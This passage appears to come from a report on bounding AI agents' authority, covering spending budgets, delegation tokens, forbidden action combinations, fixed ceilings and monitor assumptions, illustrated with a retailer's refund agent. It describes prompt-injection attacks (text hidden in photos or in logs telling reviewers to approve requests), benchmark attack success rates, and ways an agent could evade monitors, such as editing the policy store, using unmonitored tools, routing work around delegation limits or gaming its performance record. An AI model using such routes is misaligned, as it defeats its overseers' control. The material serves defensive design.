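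The live count reduced the median number of commands from 70 to 29, which is still well over 20. Enforcement did not reduce average progress on the task. The runs with quotas scored somewhat higher, though they also faced one fewer check. With only five runs per arrangement, the finding about progress is tentative. It is much less surprising that refusing a command works better than displaying a number.

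An earlier version of Heng's experiment failed because the software tracked an internal ledger instead of the shell commands the teams issued, which numbered between 22 and 67. If agents can give away money through both card refunds and store credit, the retailer could make the same mistake by counting only the refunds.

Lost messages cause a subtler problem. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a budget of two payments, one for each of two agents. The second agent makes its payment. The first sends a payment request but never receives the reply, so the controlling software assumes it has failed and returns its unit of the budget to the pool. The second agent spends that unit too, and then the first agent's payment goes through after all, which makes three payments on a budget of two.

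Zhu and Wang propose reserving the money before sending the request and keeping it charged until there is reliable evidence that the payment succeeded or didn't happen. If no such evidence arrives, the software never returns the money to the budget, so uncertain payments tie up money the agents could have used. Each retry carries the same identifier as the original request, so the counter charges it only once. Counting a payment twice would make the total wrong, whereas applying a ceiling twice is harmless. Zhu and Wang checked the method with formal models and small programs that they crashed on purpose, but they have not tested it in a company's payment system.

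The counter may also be unreachable. Zhu and Wang prove that agents cut off from one another can't all keep access to the same unspent money without a risk of spending it twice. To keep working, each needs a share set aside in advance, an idea from a 1980s database technique called escrow. The retailer could set aside $100 per project for outages and leave $3,800 in the shared counter. Small refunds would then continue during an outage without exceeding the domain's total.

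Compute is harder to budget than refunds because an agent knows the amount of a refund before paying it, but nobody knows the price of a model's response until the model has finished it. Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost, so it can block work while most of the money is unspent. A more exact estimate is close to the actual cost but adds roughly one to two seconds to each call.

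Speed is unlikely to be a problem for the retailer. In Mohammadi's test, reserving and confirming a charge took a median of 2.6 millionths of a second, on one machine and in memory. A durable counter shared between several machines would be slower, but it would have few refunds to count, since $5,000 covers only 25 refunds of $200.

Some companies may prefer to add up the payments afterwards and halt the agents when the total gets too high. Mohammadi tested a version that stopped all the agents once observed losses reached the limit. Losses reached 1.03 times the limit when information was instant, and 2.2 times when it was delayed by as long as the burst of buying lasted. The fintech company's weekend report was a control of this type, with a delay of more than two days.

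The retailer must also decide when the budget resets. If it resets at midnight, agents can pay $5,000 just before and another $5,000 just after. A rolling 24-hour total prevents this, but a patient fraudster can still spread requests over a week. When Mohammadi simulated an attacker who paced requests across three budget periods, 72% of the campaign got through. The budget also delays legitimate work, because routine orders have to wait for the next period once a sudden burst has used it up.

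### How banks divide a total

Banks face a similar problem when they divide the risk the whole firm may take among business lines such as lending and trading. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, defines *risk appetite* in its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) as the aggregate level and types of risk an institution is willing to assume within its capacity. Risk limits then "allocate" that aggregate to business lines and other levels. The measures must let the bank both divide the total into limits and add the risks back up to compare them with the total.

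This is a budget rather than a chain of minimums, because it starts from the total. Under the principles, the limits don't have to add up exactly to the risk appetite, but banks should consider how risks in different business lines are correlated or compound one another, and should run stress tests on the whole institution. Later American guidance has the same structure. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adopted guidelines for large banks in 2014. In its summary, the OCC (2025) lists a written statement of risk appetite, risk limits for front-line units and processes for handling breaches.

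The retailer could copy how banks move unused limits. The Financial Stability Board lets a business line have a higher limit if another gives up part of its own, so the institution's overall risk appetite stays the same. On a busy day, the customer-service managers could move $300 from a quiet project to returns chat without asking the council, because the domain's total wouldn't change. The retailer could also copy banks' separation of duties. A bank's chief risk officer monitors the limits independently, and business leaders may not interfere, so the returns-chat team similarly shouldn't be able to reset the counter used to limit its own agent.

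Other parts of the banking model don't suit AI agents. A bank's risk limits often apply to an estimate of what it might lose, which a trader can reduce by selling. An agent can't recover money it has refunded, so the day's total only rises. The principles also assume that breaches will happen, and set out who must report them and to whom. That is reasonable when people have time to react, but an agent can make many more payments before anyone reads the report. Payments that would exceed its budget therefore have to be blocked before they are made.

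Agents are also more likely than departments to go wrong at the same time, because many of them may run on the same model or read the same data. Mohammadi analysed benchmark tests in which agents working on different tasks came across the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of them then took the same external action. These were deliberate attacks in a test environment, so the figure is weak evidence about normal operation. It still suggests that a company should over-allocate less to twelve similar agents than to twelve human teams.

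### Which quantities need a budget

To decide whether an action needs a limit on its total, it helps to ask whether the harm adds up when an agent repeats it. An agent can work at the Execute tier all day without using it up, so the tier needs only a ceiling. A hundred refunds cost a hundred times as much as one, so spending needs a budget, usually with a ceiling on each payment as well. The figures below that don't appear elsewhere are examples.

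| Quantity | Ceiling | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | Execute | None |
| Data class | Order history, no payroll | None for the class itself |
| Money | $200 per refund | $5,000 a day for the domain |
| Messages | One recipient per message | 500 messages a day |
| Deletions, for agents that may delete | One record per request | 20 records a day |
| Compute | A maximum length for each response | A daily spending cap |

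Limits on single actions and limits on totals often belong together, as with access to data. A ceiling can restrict an agent to one class of data, such as order histories, but looking up one customer's order is very different from copying a million orders. The agent therefore also needs a budget for the number of records it can access.

Counting every action as one unit can also mislead, because a cancelled draft order costs almost nothing, while a signed long-term contract may be impossible to get out of. Mohammadi therefore charges each action according to the loss that would remain after any recovery. If the charges are too high, people notice that the agents do less work. If they are too low, the company overspends while its records show money left. At half the correct charge, 32% of runs exceeded the limit. It is safer to start with high charges and lower them as evidence comes in.

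Some harms can't be added into a single total, because there is no agreed way to express a deleted record in dollars. Separate budgets for each kind of harm avoid the need for a conversion, but even a full set of them can fail to stop permitted actions from combining into a forbidden result.

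## Passing authority from one agent to another

The returns-chat agent can hand part of its work to a *sub-agent*, another agent that does one piece of a task and reports back. For example, it might pass claims about broken items to a damage sub-agent, which examines the customer's photo and can pay refunds of up to $50. The sub-agent sits one step below the project, and the no-widening rule applies to it too: $50 ≤ $200 ≤ $300 ≤ $500.

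People set the higher limits in advance, but an agent may start a sub-agent in the middle of a conversation, with nobody watching. According to an article published by O'Reilly, the sub-agent then usually either reuses the first agent's token, which gives it all of that agent's access, or has no token, which leaves no record of whose authority it used. In one example, an analyst's assistant with access to a customer database asks another agent to summarise some transactions. The second agent then works on customer records, although no policy gave it access to them. The article gives no figures on how common the problem is, and its author is developing a token protocol to fix it.

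### Attenuation

*Attenuation* means passing on no more authority than one holds. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) traces the idea to Dennis and Van Horn's 1966 work on *capabilities*, in the older sense of unforgeable tokens that carry permission for particular operations. A program that holds a capability can give another program a weaker version, such as one for reading a file but not changing it.

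Capabilities also help with the *confused deputy* problem, which Hardy described in 1988. A deputy is a program with wide authority that acts on other programs' requests. A caller can trick it into doing something the caller isn't allowed to do, because the deputy uses its own authority. If the caller has to supply the capability for each request, the deputy can act with the caller's authority instead.

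Google researchers introduced *macaroons* in 2014. These are tokens whose holders can add restrictions but can't remove them. The issuing service keeps a secret key *K* and uses a function *H* that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse:

*s*₀ = *H*(*K*, token identifier)

*s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, "refunds only")

*s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, "at most $50")

An agent that holds *s*₁ can add the $50 restriction by computing *s*₂, then pass on *s*₂ and the list of restrictions. To remove the new restriction, the recipient would need *s*₁, which it can't work out from *s*₂. When someone presents the token, the service recomputes the series from *K* and compares the result with the value presented. It also checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

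Macaroons have two drawbacks for a company with many agents. Anyone who copies one can use it, and Asor (2026) points out in *Agent Delegation Chain* that every service that verifies macaroons has to hold the key that creates them. A later design, Biscuit, uses public-key signatures instead, so a service can verify a token without being able to issue one.

### Recording a chain and narrowing it

Many companies already use OAuth, the standard behind the prompts for permission to let an application access your account. Its 2020 token-exchange extension lets software trade one token for another at an authorisation server. The new token can record the chain of parties that acted for one another, such as the damage sub-agent acting for the returns-chat agent.

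That record doesn't reduce anyone's authority. An agent can request a token with a narrower scope, and the server will enforce it, but Muruaga (2026) notes in *Bounded Agents* that the standard doesn't define how scope should shrink at each step. If the returns-chat agent requested a token for the sub-agent with its own full $200 limit and the server issued it, the chain would look just as orderly as one with a $50 limit. Each exchange also requires contact with the server, which is awkward for agents that delegate often or lose their connection.

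Several proposals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, address parts of this problem. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a verifiable record of each delegation to the token. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets software pass on part of its authority without contacting the server each time. Asor's August draft does something similar with existing OAuth components, and Asor intends it to converge with Niyikiza's. These are working documents, not standards. Niyikiza's is an individual submission that expires in December 2026 unless a new version replaces it.

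Niyikiza's tokens list the tools an agent may call and the values it may give them. An agent can derive a narrower token by itself. The *enforcement point*, the software outside the model that checks an action before it takes effect, then verifies the whole chain using the original issuer's public key. Every link must meet six conditions:

1. The holder of the parent token signed the new one.
2. The chain is no longer than the issuer allows. A holder may lower that maximum but not raise it.
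3. The new token expires no later than its parent.
4. It permits only tools and values that its parent permits.
5. It contains a fingerprint of the exact token it came from.
6. Whoever presents the last token proves that they hold its private key.

If the returns-chat agent's token permits refunds from $0 to $200, the agent can derive a token for $0 to $50, but not one for $0 to $250, which would fail the fourth condition. The fifth condition prevents an agent with tokens for two customers' claims from attaching a sub-agent's token to the wrong claim. Even if the amounts were identical, that mistake would make the records wrong and cause errors when anyone tried to cancel one claim's tokens.

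On the OAuth mailing list, Neil (2026) objected that deriving a narrower token removes no authority, because the parent token remains valid. A sub-agent might therefore replay the parent token to another agent. Under the sixth condition, an enforcement point would reject the replayed token because the sub-agent lacks the parent's private key. But an agent that accepted the token without asking for proof of holding that key could still act on it.

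O'Reilly's article says a sub-agent should always receive fewer permissions than its parent. Niyikiza allows equal authority, which seems the better rule for software to enforce, because an agent sometimes needs to hand over a whole job, and removing one unused permission would be enough to satisfy the stricter rule. Whether the sub-agent has more permissions than its task requires is a separate question.

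Niyikiza's tokens don't control how often an agent uses a permitted tool or the order in which it uses several tools. The damage sub-agent could make repeated $50 payments, so its payments still have to count towards the retailer's budgets. It could also combine permitted actions in a harmful way.

### Scope and damage along a chain

Muruaga's paper, from August 2026, deals with such combinations. In its design, a person starts a session, and software outside the model keeps a signed record of what each agent in the chain may do and what the session has already done. Each agent has a scope with four parts:

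*S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*)

*R* lists the permitted resources, *A* the permitted types of action and *D* the permitted classes of data. *X* lists combinations of actions that the session must not contain. When an agent delegates, the software combines its scope with the one for the sub-agent's role:

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The permissions intersect and the prohibitions accumulate, as they do when a company combines its layers. For the damage sub-agent, the result might be:

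| Part | Returns-chat agent | Sub-agent's role | What the sub-agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Orders, customer records, refund service | Orders, refund service, warehouse stock | Orders, refund service |
| Types of action | Read, draft a reply, pay a refund | Read, pay a refund | Read, pay a refund |
| Data classes | Order data, contact details | Order data | Order data |
| Forbidden combinations | Read confidential data and send it outside | Pay a refund and edit the order | Both |

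The role includes warehouse stock, perhaps because another project uses the same sub-agent, but the returns-chat agent can't pass on access it doesn't have. The $50 limit is missing from the table because Muruaga's scope covers types of action, not amounts. The retailer would need something like Niyikiza's tokens to limit amounts.

Each session also has six ceilings, which can only be lowered as authority passes down the chain. They limit the number of delegation steps, the total *blast radius* (a score for potential damage), irreversible effects, data sensitivity, the mixing of domains and computing cost. Muruaga calls the set a budget, although an agent doesn't use up a limit on data sensitivity.

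The main result about delegation is that the damage within reach can't grow from one agent to the next. Every resource *r* has a score between 0 and 1. Muruaga suggests 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared document and 0.72 for a customer's personal record. For an agent *p*:

reach(*p*) = *R*(*p*) ∩ {*r* : score(*r*) ≤ maximum(*p*) − used(*p*)}

An agent can reach a resource only if its scope includes the resource and its remaining blast-radius allowance covers the score. A sub-agent's resources are a subset of its parent's because they are formed by intersection with the parent's resources. Its maximum allowance is no higher than its parent's, and everything its parent has used counts against it, so its remaining allowance is no larger. The sub-agent can therefore reach only resources that its parent can reach, and the same argument applies at every later step.

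A sub-agent must inherit the past use of the agent that created it. Suppose the returns-chat agent has a maximum of 1.0 and has used 0.5. By default, Muruaga multiplies the maximum by 0.7 at each step, so the sub-agent's maximum is 0.7. Subtracting the 0.5 already used leaves 0.2, which isn't enough to open a shared document. If the sub-agent started with a clean record, it would have 0.7 left, more than the 0.5 left to the agent that created it.

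The proof covers one line of agents, each receiving authority from the one before. Ten sub-agents started at once could each inherit the same remaining 0.2 and together use 2.0, so the session needs a shared counter, as refunds do. The result also allows the reach to stay the same at every step, so an agent complies even if it passes on everything it has.

### Forbidden combinations of permitted actions

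An agent that may read confidential files and send external email can leak the files without exceeding either permission. In Muruaga's design, the software keeps a list of the types of action taken in each session. If reading confidential files and sending external email are a forbidden pair, the software blocks all external email once a confidential file has been read in the session. The list belongs to the session, so an agent can't avoid the check by passing one of the two actions to a sub-agent. A leak can also involve an intermediate step, so the software can prohibit ordered sequences of three or more actions.

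Muruaga proves that if every outcome the company wants to prevent requires at least one forbidden pair of actions, no series of permitted actions can produce any of those outcomes. To complete a pair, an agent would have to request the second action when the first was already on record, and the software would deny the request. The proof also assumes that the software checks actions one at a time and that the list of forbidden pairs stays fixed during a session.

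The check is based on types of action, not on what an email contains. Suppose the retailer adds a sub-agent that emails couriers to arrange collections. Returns chat reads a customer record in almost every conversation, so a ban on reading records and then sending external email would block nearly every collection, even when the email contains only a parcel number.

Muruaga's remedy lets the person who starts a session declare its purpose beforehand. If the declaration explicitly authorises both actions, the software lifts the ban on that pair for the session. Under the no-widening rule, though, someone starting a session shouldn't be able to lift a ban the enterprise imposed unless the enterprise has marked that pair as one people may override. This problem doesn't arise for bans on longer sequences, because a declaration can't lift them.

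### How well the checks worked

The evaluation covers 3,154 instances, although two of the groups overlap. Its main test uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks in a simulated workspace, bank, travel service and Slack. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserted the benchmark's harmful call, as if an attacker controlled the model, so the test didn't depend on whether an attack would fool the model. Muruaga ran 609 such cases with and without the protections. In two other benchmarks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, the software checked prepared attack calls without running a model.

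| Test | Attacks that succeed without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent, stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench, disruptive (200 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench, stealthy (200 cases) | 100% | 30.0% |

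The ban on combinations was the main defence against sending data out. The reductions in destruction and manipulation came from a separate check that compares each action with the session's declared purpose. That check can miss attacks that use the same type of action as the task. This was why 14 of the 18 successful AgentDojo attacks got through, and most of those 14 added unwanted calendar entries during tasks that also required writing something. The other four deleted files, and they got through because the list of forbidden pairs didn't include reading and then deleting.

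The direct-harm result is the weakest because a single permitted action, such as a refund to the wrong person, can do the damage. The protection also depends on a complete list of forbidden pairs. When Muruaga removed one pair, successful data theft on InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. Muruaga prepared restrictions for each benchmark, whose attacks were already known, while a company would have to foresee the attacks it would face.

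The protections also stopped some legitimate work. Across 949 AgentDojo cases, the agent's task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could grant approval. With approvals available, completion fell from 73% to 60% in the Slack setting but hardly changed in the travel setting. The checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of calls, measured on an idle laptop without network delays.

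These results provide little evidence about delegation, because the three benchmarks test one agent using tools. The evidence on delegation chains comes from 99 scenarios with two to eight steps, and every scenario produced the expected result. Muruaga designed these scenarios and a separate set of attacks on the system's own rules. The software blocked 23 of the 24 harmful variants in that set. The one that succeeded split its actions between two sessions, and the software starts a new list for each session.

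Muruaga, an independent researcher, is the paper's only author and reports no trial in a working company. Nobody has yet checked the proofs by machine. The design assumes that attackers can't compromise the software that makes and enforces the decisions. On the AgentDojo benchmark, an existing system called Progent, using hand-written policies, also reduced successful attacks to 0%, and its agents completed slightly more tasks. The results therefore support strict checks outside the model more than they support this particular design.

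### Permission to delegate

An agent may be allowed to do something without being allowed to pass that authority on. *Intelligent AI Delegation* calls the permission to grant permissions a *meta-permission*. The returns-chat agent may be good at handling refunds and bad at judging whether another agent is competent or trustworthy. The paper suggests that such an agent consult an external verifier to check the proposed delegation and approve the transfer of permissions.

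*Overlaying Governance* describes six types of delegation, which a company can combine:

| Type | How it could apply to the damage sub-agent |
|---|---|
| Full | It may do anything the returns-chat agent may do |
| Scoped | It may read orders and pay refunds, and nothing else |
| Conditional | It may pay only while fraud monitoring is running |
| Depth-bounded | It may delegate a maximum of *K* further steps; with *K* = 0, it can't start sub-agents |
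| Temporal | Its authority ends after ten minutes |
| Group | Two of three supervisors must approve the delegation |

Full delegation satisfies the no-widening rule but gives up the benefit of narrowing, so the retailer would probably combine scoped, depth-bounded and temporal delegation.

The framework also requires every chain to begin with a person. It includes a proof that an agent gets access to a resource only if some person has that access, an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent, and the agent has an active session in the right part of the organisation. The software checks these conditions when the agent acts. If the supervisor at the start of the chain loses access to order records, every agent that depends on that supervisor's access loses it at the next check. In tests on simulated companies, half of the checks took less than 7 milliseconds, although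 in the largest companies the average check took about twice as long as it did without agents.

Revocation is harder when an enforcement point can verify tokens without contacting the issuer, because it may not have received notice of a cancellation. Niyikiza leaves revocation to other systems and recommends short token lifetimes. Even a central check can't settle every case, because someone may revoke a delegation at the moment an agent uses it, as Bucci and Lu point out in *Governance of Delegated Authority*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation. The retailer should decide beforehand whether a refund already in progress goes through, and record what happened.

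### Forbidding delegation

Alan Karp, a specialist in capability security who edits Bucci and Lu's draft, argues that forbidding sub-agents altogether, the simplest policy, makes systems less safe. *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* gives the example of a person who may query and update a database but has reached the maximum number of delegation steps. The person wants to run a query with a program they don't fully trust. They can't give the program a token for queries only, so they may hand over their own credential, which also permits updates. If they do, the program gets more authority than it would have through delegation, and the records no longer show whether the person or the program acted.

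Karp bases this on years of consulting and offers no data. Niyikiza independently gives a similar warning, that setting a depth limit too low increases the pressure to reuse broader tokens. People might plausibly share credentials, since most employees in Delinea's survey admitted bypassing approval for AI tools. It is less certain that agents would, because a company can keep the credentials away from them. The IETF draft *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) proposes wrapping OAuth tokens so that agents never see them. Niyikiza also requires proof of a private key, which makes a copied token useless at the enforcement point unless the agent can copy the key too.

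Neither measure prevents the other workaround Karp describes, in which the agent makes requests for someone else. Even if the returns-chat agent couldn't delegate, it could still ask another agent to examine a photo, then pay the refund itself. The payment would stay within the $200 ceiling, but the $50 limit for damage claims would no longer apply, and the record would show only the returns-chat agent.

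Karp would replace outright bans with a request not to delegate, let people break it with a stated reason, and log each exception. That seems reasonable for a narrower grant of read access, but it would be too weak for refunds, where a mistake has already cost money by the time it is logged. Karp objects to limits on who may delegate and how far, so the objection doesn't count against the requirement that each grant be no wider than the last. A depth limit still has some value, because each extra step adds an agent whose judgement the retailer has to trust. The retailer could let the returns-chat agent delegate once, set *K* = 0 for the damage sub-agent, and watch for refused requests that turn out to be legitimate.

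The confused deputy problem remains even when delegation is allowed. Suppose a photo contains text that misleads the damage sub-agent into recommending a $180 refund. The sub-agent can't pay it, but the returns-chat agent can, and may trust the recommendation. Under the capability approach, the returns-chat agent would use a $50 token for any payment prompted by a damage report. That is hard to enforce from outside the model, because a request for $180 looks the same whether it is based on the customer's order or the sub-agent's recommendation.

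## Exceptions, temporary elevation and raising a ceiling

A sub-agent can't receive more authority than its parent holds, and a project can't have more than its domain allows. Authority can still grow under these limits, because the no-widening rule only stops a layer from enlarging what it inherits. The retailer could let its returns-chat agent do more in four ways:

| Change | Example | Who may approve it |
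|---|---|---|
| Movement beneath a ceiling | The agent's refund limit rises from $100 to $200 | The project team, or software that the team has set up |
| Temporary elevation | The agent pays one refund of $280, then returns to its $200 limit | The project team, because the domain allows $300 |
| Exception | The agent pays $900 refunds for one recalled product | The AI governance council, because $900 is above the enterprise ceiling |
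| A higher ceiling | The enterprise maximum rises from $500 to $1,000 | The council |

pravitech recommends temporary elevation for the most consequential tier, so that no agent holds standing credentials for it. The agent requests the tier for one specific action, a policy engine checks the current conditions, and an approved agent receives credentials that soon expire. An intruder who takes over the agent then has little time to use them. But a short grant can still be too wide. The retailer's council doesn't allow Commit for any agent, so a policy engine that granted it for ten seconds would break the rule for ten seconds.

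### Who can approve an exception

An exception or a higher ceiling complies with the no-widening rule only if the layer that owns the ceiling, or a layer above it, approves it. The customer-service managers own the $300 ceiling, so they could approve a $450 exception, which is within the enterprise's $500 ceiling, but not a $900 one, however good the reason.

The council's approval alone doesn't raise the agent's limit. If the council enters $900 for the recalled product and the other layers keep their usual settings, the limit is min($900, $300, $200) = $200. For the exception to take effect, either the domain and the project must also record it, or the company must let the council enter it at all three layers. The first option is slower, but it lets the people who know the product and the agent refuse the exception.

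Military rules of engagement, which govern when and how units may use force, follow a similar pattern. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005) sets basic policies and procedures for American commanders. Lower commanders can generally add restrictions for their own units, but must ask their superiors for a change when a mission needs more than the rules allow. According to the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a manual for military lawyers, the rules keep commanders' actions in line with national policy, particularly when they may be unable to reach higher authority. The retailer likewise needs to decide who can approve an exception, and how to reach them, before a recall begins on a Saturday night.

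The comparison between military commanders and AI agents is imperfect. A Joint Chiefs of Staff paper describes authorities as the "left and right limits" of a commander's freedom of action, and adds that commanders must also consider their superiors' intent when deciding what they should do. Software can enforce the limits much more easily than the intent. Commanders also keep the right of self-defence whatever restrictions apply, and an AI agent has no equivalent right.

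### A fixed ceiling for an agent that changes

Zhang and Zhang give the most exact account of how an agent's authority can change while its ceiling stays fixed. Their clamp keeps the agent's active authority within the ceiling *B* set by the original grant, and only a new grant can replace *B*. In a company, the layer that owns the ceiling takes the place of the person who issues the grant.

The grant also fixes a *transition envelope*, a list of the kinds of change that it may survive. If any other kind of change occurs, the software suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action, even if that action would have been well within the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang describe six overlapping kinds of change:

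| What changes | Example at the retailer | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | The team switches to another model or edits the agent's instructions | Test the agent again |
| Capability | The refund tool gains bank transfers | Recalculate what the agent can do |
| Delegation | The agent starts a damage sub-agent | Pass on reduced authority for that subtask only |
| Task or phase | The agent goes from drafting refunds to paying them | Require a separate permission for the new phase |
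| Trust context | Text from a customer's email enters the agent's lasting memory | Record where it came from and review it before high-impact actions |
| Enforcement | Someone switches off the approval step | Stop, and let only a higher authority make such changes |

A phase change is easy to miss because the agent stays the same. A coding agent that has finished testing and is about to publish its work has the same model, tools and instructions as before, but its next action has larger consequences.

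#### The theorem and its assumptions

Zhang and Zhang's main theorem says that no change to the agent can take its protected effects outside the ceilings people have issued. Let Req(*a*) be the effects that action *a* requests, as verified by the *monitor*, the software that approves or refuses it. Let Eff(*a*) be the effects that actually follow, and *P* the agent's active authority. The short proof is a chain:

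Eff(*a*) ⊆ Req(*a*) ⊆ *P* ⊆ *B*

The action does no more than its request specifies, the request lies within the active authority, and the active authority lies within the ceiling. The short version assumes that the action stays within its request and that active and delegated authority always stay within a ceiling. It also assumes that every protected effect passes through the monitor and that the agent doesn't control the monitor.

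A longer version, which also covers delegation, has six assumptions. A failure of any one could let an agent exceed its ceiling:

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Single grant | One grant alone must justify each action | The agent combines a $200 card-refund grant with a $500 store-credit grant to pay $500 to a card |
| Complete mediation | Every protected effect comes from an action the monitor admitted | The refund service has a second entrance that nobody monitors |
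| Sound view | The monitor's estimate of what the agent could do leaves nothing out | An update lets the refund tool issue vouchers, and the monitor doesn't know |
| Sound admission | The monitor admits only actions that pass its checks | A bug lets a $240 refund through |
| Attenuating delegation | Each sub-agent gets no more than its parent, and the chain is finite | The damage sub-agent receives a $250 limit |
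| Monitor integrity | Only a higher authority, outside the agent's control, can change the monitor and its records | The agent can edit the policy store |

Zhang and Zhang use an example to show why it matters what information the monitor has. A coding agent may run local tests but may not use the network. Someone adds a network tool, and the agent's software loads it without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs a permitted test and sends the output to an outside server. The monitor applies its rules correctly but has an outdated description of the agent, so it detects only a local test and approves it every time the agent asks.

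The theorem does not show whether an action is wise, whether separately permitted actions leak information together, or where the retailer should set the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang also leave open how to tell whether a list of permitted changes is safe, since two harmless changes can together open a path that neither opens alone. The paper is purely formal, so it gives no evidence of how often companies' systems meet the six assumptions.

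### What a good record can earn

Many companies plan to give agents more freedom as they prove reliable. Suppose the returns-chat agent starts with a $50 limit, and software adds $50 after every 100 refunds that draw no complaint. The limit reaches the domain's ceiling of $300 after 500 such refunds and stops there. Without a ceiling, after 1,000 such refunds it would reach $550, which is more than the enterprise allows.

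The agent has a lot of influence over this record because it can send difficult cases to staff and pay the easy ones itself. A customer who receives money they weren't owed is unlikely to complain, so some of the agent's worst mistakes would count in its favour. Fraudsters could also make hundreds of small, legitimate returns to build up the record before making a large false claim.

Zhang and Zhang therefore treat such evidence as a way to improve reliability, not as a security boundary. If the agent can produce all the evidence needed to raise its limit, the company should assume that a compromised agent could reach the ceiling. The returns-chat agent might have a $100 limit today, but the company can rely only on the $300 ceiling to constrain an attacker. The lower limit still reduces the damage from ordinary mistakes.

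If performance could also raise the ceiling, the ceiling would guarantee only that the agent's authority stays within the highest level it could earn. This is a problem for any scheme whose final stage removes supervision altogether. The agent may look tightly controlled at the first stage, but the company has already promised it unlimited authority in return for evidence that it may be able to fabricate.

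A company can get a stronger guarantee by requiring something the agent can't supply. For example, the retailer could require a manager to review an independent sample of refunds and sign off before any limit goes above $200. A compromised agent could then earn a $200 limit but couldn't reach $300 alone. The manager has to actually check the sample, because approving whatever the agent's own report recommends adds very little protection.

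The council may consider an agent's good record when it decides whether to raise a ceiling. The record shouldn't raise the ceiling automatically, partly because handling ordinary requests well doesn't show that the agent can resist manipulation. An agent with a record of accurate refunds might still follow instructions that a customer hides in a photo.

### When a new model inherits an old grant

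Suppose the retailer replaces the model behind its returns-chat agent with a stronger one. The agent keeps its name, login and $200 limit, and every layer's ceiling still holds. But the team set that limit after testing the old model. The new model may make fewer mistakes but may also use its tools in ways the old model never tried.

Zhang and Zhang would continue the grant only if its list of permitted changes includes a change of model. Among the simpler rules they compare with this, tying a grant to an exact copy of the agent detects every change but interrupts work over harmless ones. Tying it to the list of tools would miss the new model. Even a good list of permitted changes depends on someone noticing the change, which is difficult when an outside provider updates a model without telling its customers.

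Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking whether the evidence behind a grant still applies. A test report on an agent's old model may be genuine and up to date but reveal little about the replacement model, so Shajari calls it valid but not applicable. Authority that depended on such evidence has to be justified again, even if the agent keeps its old identity.

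The company can then suspend the agent's riskier powers until it passes new tests, or let it keep only the powers for which the existing evidence still applies. I expect the second option to work well for returns chat, because the agent could keep reading orders and drafting replies while staff approved its refunds. If the earlier tests explicitly covered models of this kind, the agent could keep its full authority.

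Shajari credits Zhang and Zhang with the fixed ceiling and adds more detail on how limits beneath it are set. Applicable evidence supports specific claims about the agent, and the company's policy turns those claims into limits. Raising the ceiling requires a separate decision by someone authorised to make it.

Shajari tested this on a trading agent with a $30,000 ceiling and a working limit of $10,000 per order. When the simulated market entered conditions that the agent's tests hadn't covered, its limit fell to $1,000 and it could only propose practice trades. It regained its earlier authority when conditions returned to normal. In another test, two policies received the same evidence after a similar change. The cautious one set a $1,000 limit and stopped live trading, while the other set a $5,000 limit and let it continue. The evidence alone therefore didn't determine how much authority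 the agent should have.

These results are limited. Shajari is the only author, has pending patents in the area and used a simulated broker. The tests supplied each change to the software, so they don't show whether it can detect changes by itself. The tests show that an agent can regain lost authority, but not that it can earn more than it started with.

### Losing authority quickly and regaining it slowly

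Conditions can also change from one second to the next. pravitech describes a network fault that interrupts a service for 50 milliseconds. If an agent drops from Execute to Propose at each fault and returns as soon as the service recovers, its authority can switch back and forth many times, which pravitech calls *flapping*. If the retailer's order database failed briefly every two seconds for ten minutes, the 300 failures would cause 600 changes of tier, and staff could receive a burst of approval requests at each failure.

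The remedy is *hysteresis*, which here means making authority easier to lose than to regain. Any serious warning lowers the agent's tier immediately, but the agent regains the higher tier only after conditions have stayed good for a set period. With a ten-minute waiting period that restarts after every failure, the retailer's agent would drop to Propose once and return to Execute ten minutes after the last fault. Staff would approve refunds for about twenty minutes. If the waiting period didn't restart, it could end while the database was still failing.

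pravitech bases downgrades on facts such as tool errors, missing data and the number of recent requests, and not on how confident the model claims to be. Shajari adds that protected software has to keep the history of downgrades, because an agent that supplies its own history could leave out the latest one. pravitech's sample program is weak here. It accepts the caller's word on whether a waiting period is active, just as it does for the project's maximum tier.

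A downgrade should also stop actions that the agent has already queued. Shajari gives each version of an agent's authority a number and attaches that number to every approval. If the agent's authority changes before a queued action runs, the numbers no longer match and the software rejects the action. In the trading test, this stopped an outdated order before it reached the simulated broker. A change to a dashboard's colour theme did not change the number. Shajari's design is less disruptive than Wu and colleagues' design, in which any new policy version cancels an approval, but it relies on the software to identify which changes affect the agent's authority.

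Attackers can exploit fast downgrades. Someone who sends the retailer malformed requests could keep its agent at Propose and overwhelm the staff with approval requests. Shajari suggests asking for a second source before acting on ambiguous warnings, while still responding at once to a confirmed security failure. pravitech warns that an attacker could also force a downgrade and then plant a note in the agent's logs telling the reviewer to approve a request for a VIP. The approval screen should therefore show facts taken directly from the company's records instead of the agent's account.

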